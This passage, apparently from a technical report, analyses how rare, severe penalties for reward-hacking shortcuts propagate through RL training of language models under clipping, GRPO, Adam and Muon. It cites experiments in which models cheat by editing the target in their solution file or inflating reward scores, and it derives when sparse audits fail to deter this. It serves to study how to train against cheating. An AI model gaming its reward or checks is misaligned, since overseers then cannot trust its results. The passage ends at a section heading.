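Even without ratio clipping, penalties become less effective as violations become rarer. Most policies end in a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores, or logits, into probabilities. With two actions it reduces to the one-parameter model, where the probability of the shortcut is x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let t be training time, measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The average push on θ per unit of t is x(1 − x)(1 − qF), as in the plain update. A small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so

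dx/dt = −(qF − 1) × x²(1 − x)².

Once x is small, 1 − x is close to 1, and the solution is approximately

x ≈ 1 / ((qF − 1)t).

When qF is much larger than 1, this is about 1/(qFt). The equation contains x twice. The first is there because the model takes the shortcut in only a fraction x of episodes, so penalties become rarer as x falls. The second comes from the softmax, because a given change in θ has less effect on a probability that is already near zero.

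With q = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting probability of 50%, the full equation gives the following training times:

| Target probability of the shortcut | Updates with F = 200 | Updates with F = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,800 | 570 |
| 0.1% | 101,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 million | 5.3 million |

Increasing F tenfold makes training 19 times faster, because qF − 1 rises from 1 to 19. Multiplying the learning rate by 19 would have the same average effect. With either change, each further tenfold reduction in violations still takes about ten times as long as the one before. These figures assume that updates are small enough for averages to be a good guide, which becomes less realistic as F grows.

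PPO therefore needs at least 59 batches, and that many can be enough only if nearly every batch contains a penalty. When the model takes the shortcut in only one episode out of a thousand, a check with q = 0.01 catches it about once in 98 batches of 1,024 episodes.

The slowdown also protects the model, because an action that has become rare seldom appears in new episodes and so is seldom penalized again. Training on old episodes removes this protection, because the program may still be penalizing an answer that was common when it was collected but has since become rare. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π, where π is the action's probability. This gradient shrinks towards 0 as a rewarded action becomes certain, but it grows towards 1 as a punished action becomes rare, so the downward push on the punished action's logit does not weaken.

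Fan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in practice. They replaced the clipped objective with an unclipped, REINFORCE-style one while training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. When they did this only for correct answers, training remained stable, and peak accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 47.7% to 51.2%. When they did it for wrong answers too, the gradient grew sharply and training broke down within 25 steps. They therefore keep ratio clipping for negative advantages.

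### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Penalizing an action y in a softmax policy lowers the logit of y in proportion to 1 − π(y) and raises the logit of every other action v in proportion to π(v). The logits of the likeliest alternatives therefore rise the most, even though the penalty gave no information about which alternative is best.

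Suppose a model has three honest approaches and a shortcut, with a separate logit for each. The check catches one shortcut, and the program makes one plain update with a learning rate of 0.01, ignoring the gain of 1:

| Action | Before | After a penalty of 100 | After a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest approach A | 60% | 70.8% | 98.6% |
| Honest approach B | 25% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Honest approach C | 10% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
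| Shortcut | 5% | 1.3% | 0.0000015% |

The larger penalty nearly eliminates the shortcut, but also two honest approaches that the program never punished. If B was the only approach that worked on hard problems, the model can no longer solve them.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which builds on their work, points out that negative gradients appear in many kinds of language-model training, including GRPO and attempts to make models unlearn information. Many of these methods reverse the sign of an ordinary update, which removes the usual guarantees that training will converge.

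The effect depends on how likely the punished action was. If the check had instead punished approach A with a penalty of 100, A would have fallen from 60% to 45%, and the other three actions would have become more likely. Squeezing is worst when the punished action was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same pattern in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The problem occurs with "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have a low probability under the model. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often not enough, and the push against the rejected answer remains too large.

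Wrong answers are more useful for training when they are plausible to the model. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a second model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning. A designer who punishes shortcuts cannot choose plausible examples in this way, because successful training makes every remaining shortcut unlikely.

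A penalty also affects prompts that did not appear in the batch. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, sets out Ren and Sutherland's formula for how one training step on prompt x changes the log-probabilities on another prompt x′:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x).

Here η is the learning rate. G is the slope of the loss at the training example, so it grows with the penalty. K measures how similarly the network's outputs on the two prompts respond to a change in the parameters, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. When K is large, a tenfold penalty also has about ten times the effect on x′, as long as the step is small enough for the formula to hold. Severely punishing a shortcut in one programming task can change how the model approaches similar tasks, including tasks it used to do honestly.

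### Training on wrong answers alone

Negative updates are not harmful in themselves. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 7,500 problems, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. In one version they used only the right answers, and in another only the wrong ones. They had to switch off advantage normalization for both, since it would have turned equal rewards into zeros. The results on MATH, a set of test problems, were:

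| Training signal | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with the reward for right answers cut to 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on its mistakes did nearly as well as the models trained with GRPO and PPO, and it kept a wider range of solutions. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same softmax formula that produces squeezing. A penalty moves probability to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model, and in a well-trained model these are often correct. This is compatible with the account of squeezing because the experiment penalized mistakes the model was still making fairly often, not actions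 it had almost stopped taking.

The last row of the table comes closest to a test of severity, because the penalty for a wrong answer there is ten times as large as the reward for a right one. This weighting did slightly better than GRPO on both measures. When Fan and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model, the model averaged 57.0% over five mathematics tests, compared with 55.8% with GRPO and 61.3% with their own method. But penalties were frequent in both studies, and the ratio was far below the 200 to one of the running example.

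When Zhu and colleagues trained models only on wrong answers, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, which did not happen when they kept a small reward for right answers. They suggest that penalties alone may not preserve a model's existing knowledge over long training runs. Their experiments used only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, so a model with fewer good alternatives to its wrong answers might benefit less from penalties.

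## Gradient clipping and Adam

If a program neither clips the reward nor normalizes the advantage, a penalty can reach the gradient at full size. Gradient clipping and Adam then limit its effect on the parameters. Many programs shorten gradients that are longer than a set limit, and most pass the result to Adam, an optimizer whose steps depend very little on the gradient's size.

### Shortening the gradient

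Clipping by global norm treats the gradient as one long arrow with an entry for every parameter. Its length, or norm, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the length exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies every entry by the same factor:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖).

The clipped gradient keeps its direction but has length c. *ZClip* (2025) illustrates the method with a threshold of 1.0, a common choice in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. For PPO, *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson et al., 2024) used thresholds of 0.5 on Atari games and 1 on the survival game Craftax.

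In the one-parameter example, a caught shortcut's penalty contributes 0.5 × F to the gradient, or F/400 once the program averages over a batch of 200 episodes. Suppose that other parameters carry the batch's ordinary lessons, such as how to solve the task, with a combined length of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, and ignoring the gains from uncaught shortcuts, clipping gives:

| F | Gradient length before clipping | Penalty's part after clipping | Ordinary lessons after clipping |
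|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

Raising the penalty above about 400 barely strengthens the update against the shortcut, but it removes more of the other learning signal in the batch. Gradients from batches without a penalty are usually short enough to avoid clipping, so the gains in those batches keep their full weight. Reward clipping creates the same imbalance. If nearly every gradient is longer than the threshold, clipping reduces them to the same length, and a batch with a severe penalty counts only as much as any other clipped batch.

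Normalizing the advantages does not always prevent this. In Ellis and colleagues' outline of PPO, the gradient of the value function's error is added to the gradient of the policy objective before the optimizer step. A penalty of 1,000,000 may have a normalized advantage of only −8, but the value function's squared error still has a slope of about two million. If one threshold applies to the combined gradient and the value targets have not been rescaled, clipping shrinks the policy's part of that update to almost nothing.

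### Adam's two running averages

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then moves the parameter by the learning rate α times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second:

θ ← θ + α × m / (√v + ε).

Here g points in the direction that raises the objective, and ε again prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, although *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives 0.95 to 0.98 as common values of β₂ for language models.

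Multiplying every gradient by 200 multiplies both m and √v by 200, so Adam's steps stay the same as long as ε is negligible. If a parameter's gradient is constant, Adam moves the parameter by one learning rate per step, whatever the gradient's size. A common factor cancels, as it does in PopArt, but a penalty whose gradient is large relative to the others can still dominate m.

### What a single spike does

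Suppose one batch contains a severe penalty, which gives a parameter a gradient of size S, and all its other gradients are negligible. After k further steps, the averages are

m = (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏS and v = (1 − β₂)β₂ᵏS².

Dividing m by √v cancels S, so the parameter's movement at that step, in learning rates, is

(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) × (β₁/√β₂)ᵏ.

The first step (k = 0) is 3.2 learning rates for β₂ = 0.999 and 0.45 for β₂ = 0.95. Older gradients can only add to v, so the spike's contribution to this step can never be larger. The later steps shrink by a constant factor, so the total movement is a geometric series:

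(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) × 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂).

With β₁ = 0.9, a single very large gradient causes Adam to move a parameter a total of about 32 times the learning rate if β₂ = 0.999, and about 6 times if β₂ = 0.95. A penalty of 1,000,000 moves the parameter no further than a penalty of 1,000, provided both are large enough to dominate Adam's running averages.

At PPO's Atari learning rate of 0.00025, a movement of 32 times the learning rate changes θ by 0.008. In the one-parameter example, this lowers the probability of the shortcut from 50% to 49.8%. A single plain update with F = 200 and a learning rate of 0.01 lowered it to 27%. A real network has millions of parameters that move together, so its behaviour can change much more. But Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount, even one that the penalty barely affected, if that parameter's other gradients are small enough.

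The spike must be large for its size to stop mattering. If a parameter's gradients usually have size b, the first step depends on S/b as follows:

| Spike relative to the usual gradient | First step, β₂ = 0.999 | First step, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.45 |

A more severe penalty therefore moves the parameters somewhat further, but only until the gradient spike reaches about 100 times the usual gradient for β₂ = 0.999, or about 10 times for β₂ = 0.95.

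Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, prove that Adam's response to a single spike is bounded whenever β₂ is greater than β₁². With β₁ = 0.9, their bound on any one step works out to 7.3 learning rates for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.2 for β₂ = 0.95. If β₂ were below 0.81, the average of the gradient would retain the spike longer than the average of its square, and later steps could grow with the size of the penalty. Patitucci and Mokhtari propose dividing each gradient by its running scale before averaging, which removes this possibility.

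### The slowdown afterwards

The spike stops moving the parameter after a few dozen steps, but it stays in v for much longer. Suppose β₂ = 0.999 and √v equals the usual gradient b when a spike of 1,000b arrives. The spike adds 0.001 × (1,000b)² = 1,000b² to v, so √v rises to about 32b and ordinary updates shrink about 32-fold.

After k more steps, v is approximately b²(1 + 1,000 × 0.999ᵏ). The spike's contribution to v falls to b² after about 6,900 steps, when updates are still only 71% of their normal size. They reach 95% after about 9,100 steps. Over the whole recovery, the parameter loses the equivalent of about 5,600 ordinary updates. The enlarged divisor also shrinks the update from any further penalty in that period.

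With β₂ = 0.95, the same spike shrinks ordinary updates about 224-fold, but they return to 71% of their normal size after about 210 steps, and the total loss is about 180 updates. The lower setting weakens the penalty's own effect and greatly shortens the slowdown that follows.

A penalty ten times larger still moves the affected parameters by 32 times the learning rate, but at β₂ = 0.999 it lengthens the recovery by about 4,600 steps. Training a language model with reinforcement learning may take only a few hundred steps, so one such penalty could slow updates to those parameters for the rest of training.

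Clipping before Adam prevents most of the damage, because the optimizer averages the shortened gradient. How much it helps depends on the ordinary gradient length. Take a spike of 1,000 times the usual gradient in every parameter, a threshold of 1 and β₂ = 0.999:

| Usual gradient length | Spike after clipping, relative to usual | Total movement from the spike, in learning rates | Shrinkage of ordinary updates |
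|---|---|---|---|
| Any, no clipping | 1,000 | 32 | 32-fold |
| 0.005 | 200 | 31 | 6.4-fold |
| 0.05 | 20 | 17 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Negligible |

In the last row, the program loses the ordinary learning from one batch instead of from thousands of updates, but it also loses most of the penalty's effect. A fixed threshold gives less protection later in training if gradients shrink, as they often do.

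### Measurements in reinforcement learning

Ellis and colleagues analysed a gradient that suddenly becomes k times as large and stays there. This would happen if a designer sharply raised the penalty for a violation that appears in nearly every batch. For very large k, the first update is again 3.2 times the learning rate. By their formula, the updates peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps and then slowly return to 1 times the learning rate, so the larger penalty speeds up change only temporarily.

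Ellis and colleagues measured much smaller jumps. When PPO began training on a new batch in Craftax, the gradient's length rose by about 29% and then fell below its initial level. The updates overshot at first, as predicted, but shrank much faster than the formula implies. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not test it on a spike close to a thousandfold. They also point out that reinforcement learning programs often set ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸, which makes Adam less sensitive to sudden large gradients after a period of very small ones.

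Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested a wider range of scales in *Return-based Scaling*, training a relative of DQN on Atari games with Adam and without gradient clipping. In 12 games, losses above about 1 all led to updates of roughly the same size, while smaller losses led to smaller updates. Adam's ε determined this threshold. Across 57 games, dividing the errors by an estimate of their typical size did not meaningfully change the agent's scores, which Schaul and colleagues attribute mainly to Adam.

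The same division helped greatly when one network learned ten value functions with different reward scales and discount factors. Adam divides a parameter's combined gradient by a single number, so it cannot stop the largest of several objectives from dominating. A severe penalty can dominate the rest of what the network is learning in the same way.

One of the games, Asterix, has a six-digit score counter that resets when it reaches a million, so an agent trained on the change in score then receives a reward of −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Schaul and colleagues call the reset disruptive to any agent. In their ten-function setup, an agent with PopArt repeatedly collapsed as its scale jumped, while an agent whose scale came from the entire training run learned stably. Adam's bounded steps did not by themselves make such a penalty harmless.

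### Where the size of the gradient still counts

Adam's step size is not independent of the gradient's scale where √v is not much larger than ε. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) measured √v in a language model with ε at 10⁻⁶ and found it at or below ε for roughly 40% to 71% of the entries in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers, and 38% to 63% of those in the output layer. For these parameters, a larger gradient still produces a larger step, at least until it raises √v well above ε.

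Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) omits Adam's division and running averages, and only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They trained language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, mostly with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8% on six tests with SGD and 55.6% with AdamW. On programming, SGD raised a smaller model's average first-try accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, though SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW.

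By contrast, when Schaul and colleagues used SGD on Atari, scores stayed close to random play at every learning rate they tried. One likely reason for the difference is that the language models' gradients were already on a fairly uniform scale. Mukherjee and colleagues found that √v varied about 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. With SGD, a gradient ten times larger gives a step ten times larger unless it is clipped, so a penalty's severity can again affect the size of the update. But advantage normalization had already limited the signal in the language-model experiments, which did not test severe penalties.

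### Gradient spikes in language-model training

The best evidence about very large spikes comes from research on pretraining. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports gradient spikes up to 1,000 times the typical size in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved the training of a 60-million-parameter model. In a simulation with β₂ = 0.999, Adam's average of the gradient recovered from a spike after about 50 steps, but its average of the squared gradient had not recovered after more than 200, in line with the calculation above.

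Their optimizer, SPAM, limits any gradient entry to about 71 times its running scale and resets both averages every 500 steps. They compared methods by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. For the largest model, perplexity was 16.13 with Adam, 15.22 with Adam and norm clipping at 1, and 14.66 with SPAM. Norm clipping helped much less at 130 million parameters, where it lowered perplexity from 24.91 to 24.88.

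By the single-spike formula, a severe penalty would still move a parameter by about 29 times the learning rate with SPAM's limit, compared with 32 times without it, and SPAM's resets would end the slowdown within 500 steps. A designer who wants rare penalties to affect training might prefer SPAM to a tight limit on the whole gradient.

A newer method, *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reduces the penalty far more. It clips the gradient of each block of parameters separately, to at most 1.04 times the running average of that block's gradient length. They argue that one threshold for the whole network can miss a spike in a single block. In pretraining, AdaGC cut the number of sudden jumps in the loss from 52 under ordinary norm clipping to none for a Mixtral model, and from 54 to 1 for Qwen3-1.7B. But under AdaGC, a penalty 1,000 times the usual size would count only 4% more than an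 ordinary gradient.

Lowering β₂ is another remedy for loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that values below 0.999 consistently made them less frequent in a 187-million-parameter language model. The AdaGC experiments showed a similar benefit from setting β₂ to 0.95.

Wang and colleagues trace gradient spikes to causes such as bad data, hardware faults and rounding errors. The argument for suppressing these spikes is that they teach the model nothing useful. A deliberate penalty is meant to teach the model something, but a rule based only on gradient size treats equally large gradients from a penalty and a fault the same way.

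### Muon

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, replaces Adam for the weight matrices inside the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with it. Embeddings and some other parameters still use AdamW.

For each matrix, Muon keeps a running sum M of past gradients, in which older gradients shrink by a factor μ at every step. According to *NorMuon* (2025), Muon divides M by its length and then applies about five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration. This brings the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, close to 1. The update is the result times the learning rate. Muon therefore discards the gradient's overall size and evens out the differences between directions.

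A severe penalty cannot enlarge a Muon step, and Muon keeps no average of squared gradients that would shrink later steps. But the penalty can affect the direction of the steps for longer than under Adam. With μ = 0.95, steady ordinary gradients add up in the momentum to 20 times a single one. A spike of 1,000 times the usual gradient stays larger than that sum for about 76 steps, and a spike of 10,000 times for about 121. Because each step has a fixed size, the total movement from the spike grows with the logarithm of the penalty, whereas under Adam it levels off. Clipping the gradient first would shorten the effect.

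The spike can also weaken updates in other directions. Dividing M by its norm makes the singular values of every other direction very small, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) explains that the Newton–Schulz iterations fail to restore directions whose singular values are too small.

Random noise partly restores the influence of gradient size. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) shows that when noise dominates a small average gradient, Muon's expected update is proportional to that average. The result assumes Gaussian noise, which almost never produces extreme values, so it does not apply to a penalty that occurs one time in 10,000.

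Evidence from reinforcement learning is still limited. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on the household tasks of ALFWorld. In one comparison, success late in training was 66% with Muon at a high learning rate and 38% with AdamW, but Muon's updates were about 3.5 times as large. When they scaled Muon's updates to roughly AdamW's size, success fell to 26%. The larger steps therefore account for much of the gain, although the rescaling also changed how the updates were spread across layers. The penalty for an invalid action was only 0.01, so the runs are weak evidence of how Muon handles a severe penalty.

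## Whether severity can replace checking once penalties are capped

Becker's idea of replacing frequent checks with severe penalties can fail in two ways during training. The program may cap the penalty, so that a larger F cannot make up for a lower q. Or the penalty may keep its full size but occur so rarely that what the model learns depends on chance.

### Raw rewards: the same number of checks

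With raw rewards and plain gradient steps, nothing caps F. Suppose a stretch of training contains N shortcuts, and a check catches each with probability q. The number of catches averages Nq, with a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q)). Multiplying both by F gives the average total penalty and its random variation. Their ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio, is

NqF / (F√(Nq(1 − q))) = √(Nq / (1 − q)).

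The penalty size F cancels because a larger penalty increases the signal and the noise by the same factor. When q is small, the signal-to-noise ratio is about the square root of the expected number of catches.

Including the gain of 1 from each shortcut, the average push away from the shortcut is proportional to N(qF − 1), and the ratio becomes

(1 − 1/(qF)) × √(Nq / (1 − q)).

The first factor is ½ whenever qF = 2. For the total push to point away from the shortcut about 98% of the time, the whole expression has to reach about 2:

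| Checking rate q | Penalty size F | Shortcuts needed | Catches among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 144 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1,584 | 16 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 16 |

A lower checking rate spreads roughly the same number of catches over more episodes. If half of all answers take the shortcut and the program picks answers to check at random, it has to check about 30 answers in every row. Trading a lower checking rate for a larger penalty therefore saves no checks and requires more episodes. Raising F without limit at a fixed q helps somewhat, because the first factor rises from ½ to 1, so four catches are enough. No penalty can reduce the number of catches needed much further, because the shortcut is always rewarded during a stretch without a catch.

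F cancels only against the noise from the penalty itself. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of s, raising a small penalty makes it easier to distinguish from that variation until F√q reaches s. With s = 1 and q = 0.01, that happens at F = 10, well below the 100 needed for deterrence.

Wang and colleagues, who compared frequent mild audits with rare severe ones, used a setup close to this one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from a reward model, without dividing by the standard deviation, for 600 steps of 512 answers each. An audit replaced the score with a more reliable one and subtracted F times the amount by which the first score had been inflated, beyond a tolerance. Two other models then compared the final answers with those from before reinforcement learning:

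| Audit rate | F | Audits per step | Win rate | Reward gain not backed by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 26 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 102 | 71.4% | 11% |

Rare audits with severe fines halved the unearned part of the reward but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate and −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined answers dominated each update when audits were rare. More frequent audits also add more reliable scores to training, which could improve the answers even without deterrence. But a 5% audit rate with no fine gave a win rate of only 68.0%, so the reliable scores explain only part of the improvement at that rate.

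### GRPO: an unlimited penalty in a group of eight

Under GRPO, the exchange fails even on average. Take the earlier group of eight, with four shortcuts and q = 0.01, but make the penalty unlimited. The 96% of groups without a catch each push the one-parameter model toward the shortcut by 0.5 times the learning rate. In 3.9% of groups, the check catches one shortcut, whose advantage is capped. The three that escape still have a positive advantage, so the push away from the shortcut is only 0.19. On average, each group contributes

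0.961 × 0.5 = 0.480 toward the shortcut and 0.039 × 0.19 = 0.007 away from it.

Groups with several catches add less than 0.001. With the sample formula for the standard deviation, the first figure is 0.45, and the second still rounds to 0.007.

If the check catches k of the four shortcuts, the push away from the shortcut is 0.5 × √(k/(8 − k)). Weighting each case by its probability and setting the total push to zero gives a catch rate of q ≈ 0.25. Even with an unlimited penalty, the check has to catch more than about a quarter of shortcuts before training discourages them.

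The required checking rate rises as the shortcut becomes rarer. It is 35% when two of the eight answers take the shortcut and 50% when only one does. A single shortcut has an advantage of +2.65 if it goes undetected and −2.65 if it is caught, so the two outcomes balance at 50%. At a checking rate of 30%, training would discourage the shortcut while half the answers take it, but encourage it again once only one in eight does.

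*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proves the general result behind this example. If the program only subtracts the group's mean, the checks affect the average update only through the product of the checking rate, q, and the change in reward, as in Becker's exchange. If it also divides by the group's standard deviation and checks answers independently, the push on the shortcut approaches its value without checks as q approaches zero, however large the penalty.

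They also tested in training whether a larger penalty can replace checking. In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. A successful cheat earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure earns 0.2. One scheme checks every passing answer and lowers a cheat's reward to −0.8, a penalty of 2. Another checks 28% of passing answers and lowers a detected cheat's reward to −5.94, a penalty of 7.14. The expected penalty for a cheat, qF, is therefore 2 in both schemes. For a group of four cheats and four failures, the push toward cheating is +0.468 without checks, −0.468 with full checking, and +0.016 with 28% checking and the larger penalty. At that checking rate, even an unlimited penalty would lower the push only to about −0.04.

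The trained models behaved accordingly. Cheats made up about 25% of answers at the start. After 30 to 40 steps with the 28% check rate and the larger penalty, they still made up 19% with division by the standard deviation, but 0.8% without it. The comparison used one run per setting.

Without the division, a more severe penalty did replace most of the checking, but the models were less accurate. Over three runs, they solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the same checking budget and the milder penalty of 2, where the program chose which groups to check. Models trained with full checking came within about two points of those milder-penalty models. Li and colleagues conclude that the randomness of an update affects training even when the update is right on average.

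A programming task also tested severity with the division in place. Cheating earned 3 more than an honest failure. Checks occurred with probability q = 0.4 and imposed a penalty of 15 for cheating, so the expected penalty was twice the gain. Checking answers individually suppressed cheating in one run, but in another, cheating rose back to 13.7%. Checking whole groups at the same rate failed to suppress it in either run. When a group contains only cheats and honest failures and a check catches every cheat, the normalized advantages change sign but not size, so training discourages cheating only if q exceeds 50%. This threshold is approximate because the real groups also contained correct answers.

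A correction outside the normalized reward may need fewer checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applied such a correction alongside GRPO while training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence. The correction made cheating less likely even when the program audited only a quarter of the accepted answers.

### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting has rare, severe losses of its own. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an overconfident forecast usually does slightly better than an accurate one and occasionally much worse. If an event has a true probability of 90%, a forecast of 99% beats a forecast of 90% by 0.095 when the event happens and loses by 2.303 when it doesn't. On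 average it loses:

0.9 × 0.095 − 0.1 × 2.303 = −0.14.

All the answers in a GRPO group face the same outcome. If half say 99% and half say 90%, dividing by the standard deviation turns both the small gap and the large gap into a gap of 2. The overconfident forecast then wins on average:

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = +1.6.

It would win for any event more likely than not. In a test with 20 categories of artificial questions, models trained with GRPO did forecast 99%, the highest value available, for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every category below it. In a second test, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error measures the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies:

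| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO (a relative of REINFORCE) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four were about equally accurate when forecasts were scored only as yes or no. Changing the ratio clipping limit from 20% to 0.1% made almost no difference to results on the artificial questions, so ratio clipping was not the cause.

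*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. With large groups, GRPO trains the model toward a distorted forecast, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.048 if the event happens and 1.15 if it doesn't, so training moves the forecast toward 99.5% instead of 90%. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes.

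They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast real events, with and without the division. They tried both a logarithmic reward and the Brier score, which uses squared errors. With either reward, the division made the forecasts increasingly worse by both measures, mainly because they became too extreme. The model still picked the right outcome about as often. Severe losses were much smaller here than in the running example. Even a logarithmic reward penalizes a forecaster by only 4.6 for giving 1% to something that then happens.

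### One divisor for the whole batch

If a program divides a large batch by a single standard deviation s and half the answers take the shortcut, the average push is

0.25 × (1 − qF) / s,

so training discourages the shortcut whenever qF exceeds 1. Severity still has a limited effect, because s grows with F. For a very large penalty and a small q, s is about F√(q/2), and the push levels off at about 0.35√q. Checking 100 times less often then makes the push ten times weaker, and no increase in F can restore it. At q = 0.0001, a batch also needs about 200,000 answers to contain ten catches.

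### Adam and the square root of q

Adam leads to the same square root by another route. Suppose every batch contains one shortcut, whose log-probability has gradient h, and the penalty far outweighs the gain. A batch then has a gradient of about −Fh with probability q and almost none otherwise. If catches are frequent enough for Adam's averages to settle, the average gradient m is near −qFh and the average squared gradient v is near qF²h². The parameter moves by

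m / √v = −qFh / (√q × Fh) = −√q

learning rates per update. At q = 0.25 it moves half a learning rate, and at q = 0.01 a tenth, whatever F is. With more shortcuts per batch, the chance that a batch contains a catch roughly takes the place of q, so larger batches partly make up for rare checks.

If catches are rare, v shrinks between them and the gains from uncaught shortcuts regain their strength. With β₂ = 0.999, √v falls by a factor of e^(−k/2,000) over k updates, so a gain at that point moves the parameter e^(k/2,000) times as far as it would have right after the catch. Adding up the gains over the T updates between two catches gives the penalty that outweighs them:

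F > 2,000 × (e^(T/2,000) − 1).

For small T this is close to F > T, which is Becker's rule F > 1/q. For large T the required penalty grows exponentially:

| Updates between catches | Penalty needed with plain updates | Penalty needed with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 295,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 44 million |

The calculation is for evenly spaced catches and a penalty large enough to dominate v throughout. With β₂ = 0.95, the exponential growth begins after a few dozen updates.

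### The setups compared

The next table applies each setup to the running example, with half the answers taking the shortcut. A positive number means training favours the shortcut. The numbers are average pushes in multiples of the learning rate, except in the Adam row, which shows the movement per update when each batch contains one shortcut.

| Training setup | q = 0.01, F = 200 | q = 0.01, F = 1,000,000 | q = 0.0001, F = 20,000 |
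|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards, plain updates | −0.25 | −2,500 | −0.25 |
| Penalty clipped to −1 as a separate reward | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | +0.47 | +0.47 | +0.50 |
| One divisor, very large batch | −0.018 | −0.035 | −0.0018 |
| Adam | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.04 |

The expected penalty qF is 2 in the first and last columns, but only plain updates on raw rewards push against the shortcut by the same average amount in both. Scaling rewards by a single divisor makes that push ten times weaker in the last column, and Adam reverses it there. Under clipping, no penalty deters the shortcut unless q exceeds g/F_max. In both columns q is below that threshold, so the updates favour the shortcut.

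### A KL term

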